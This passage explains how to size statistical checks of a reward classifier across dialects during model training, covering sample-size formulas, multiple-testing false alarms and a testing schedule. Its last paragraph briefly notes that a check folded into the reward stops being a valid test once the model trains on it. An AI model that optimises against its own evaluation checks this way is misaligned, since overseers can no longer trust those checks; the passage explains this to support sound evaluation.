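n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

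The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, meaning a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 5 and 10 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

With 100 texts from each dialect, the developer would miss this difference nearly three times in four. Telling 5 per cent from 7 per cent would take about 2,200 texts per dialect. Because training uses the raw score, the developer should also compare the average scores of harmless texts between dialects. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 250 texts per dialect.

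Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. A sensible schedule is to run the cheap automatic checks often and the full human and dialect checks at the start, middle and end of training.

If a check fails, the developer should return to an earlier version of the model and have people read the answers that changed most. Adding the failed check to the reward may improve the next run, but the model will then be training on that check, so the developer will need a new one.
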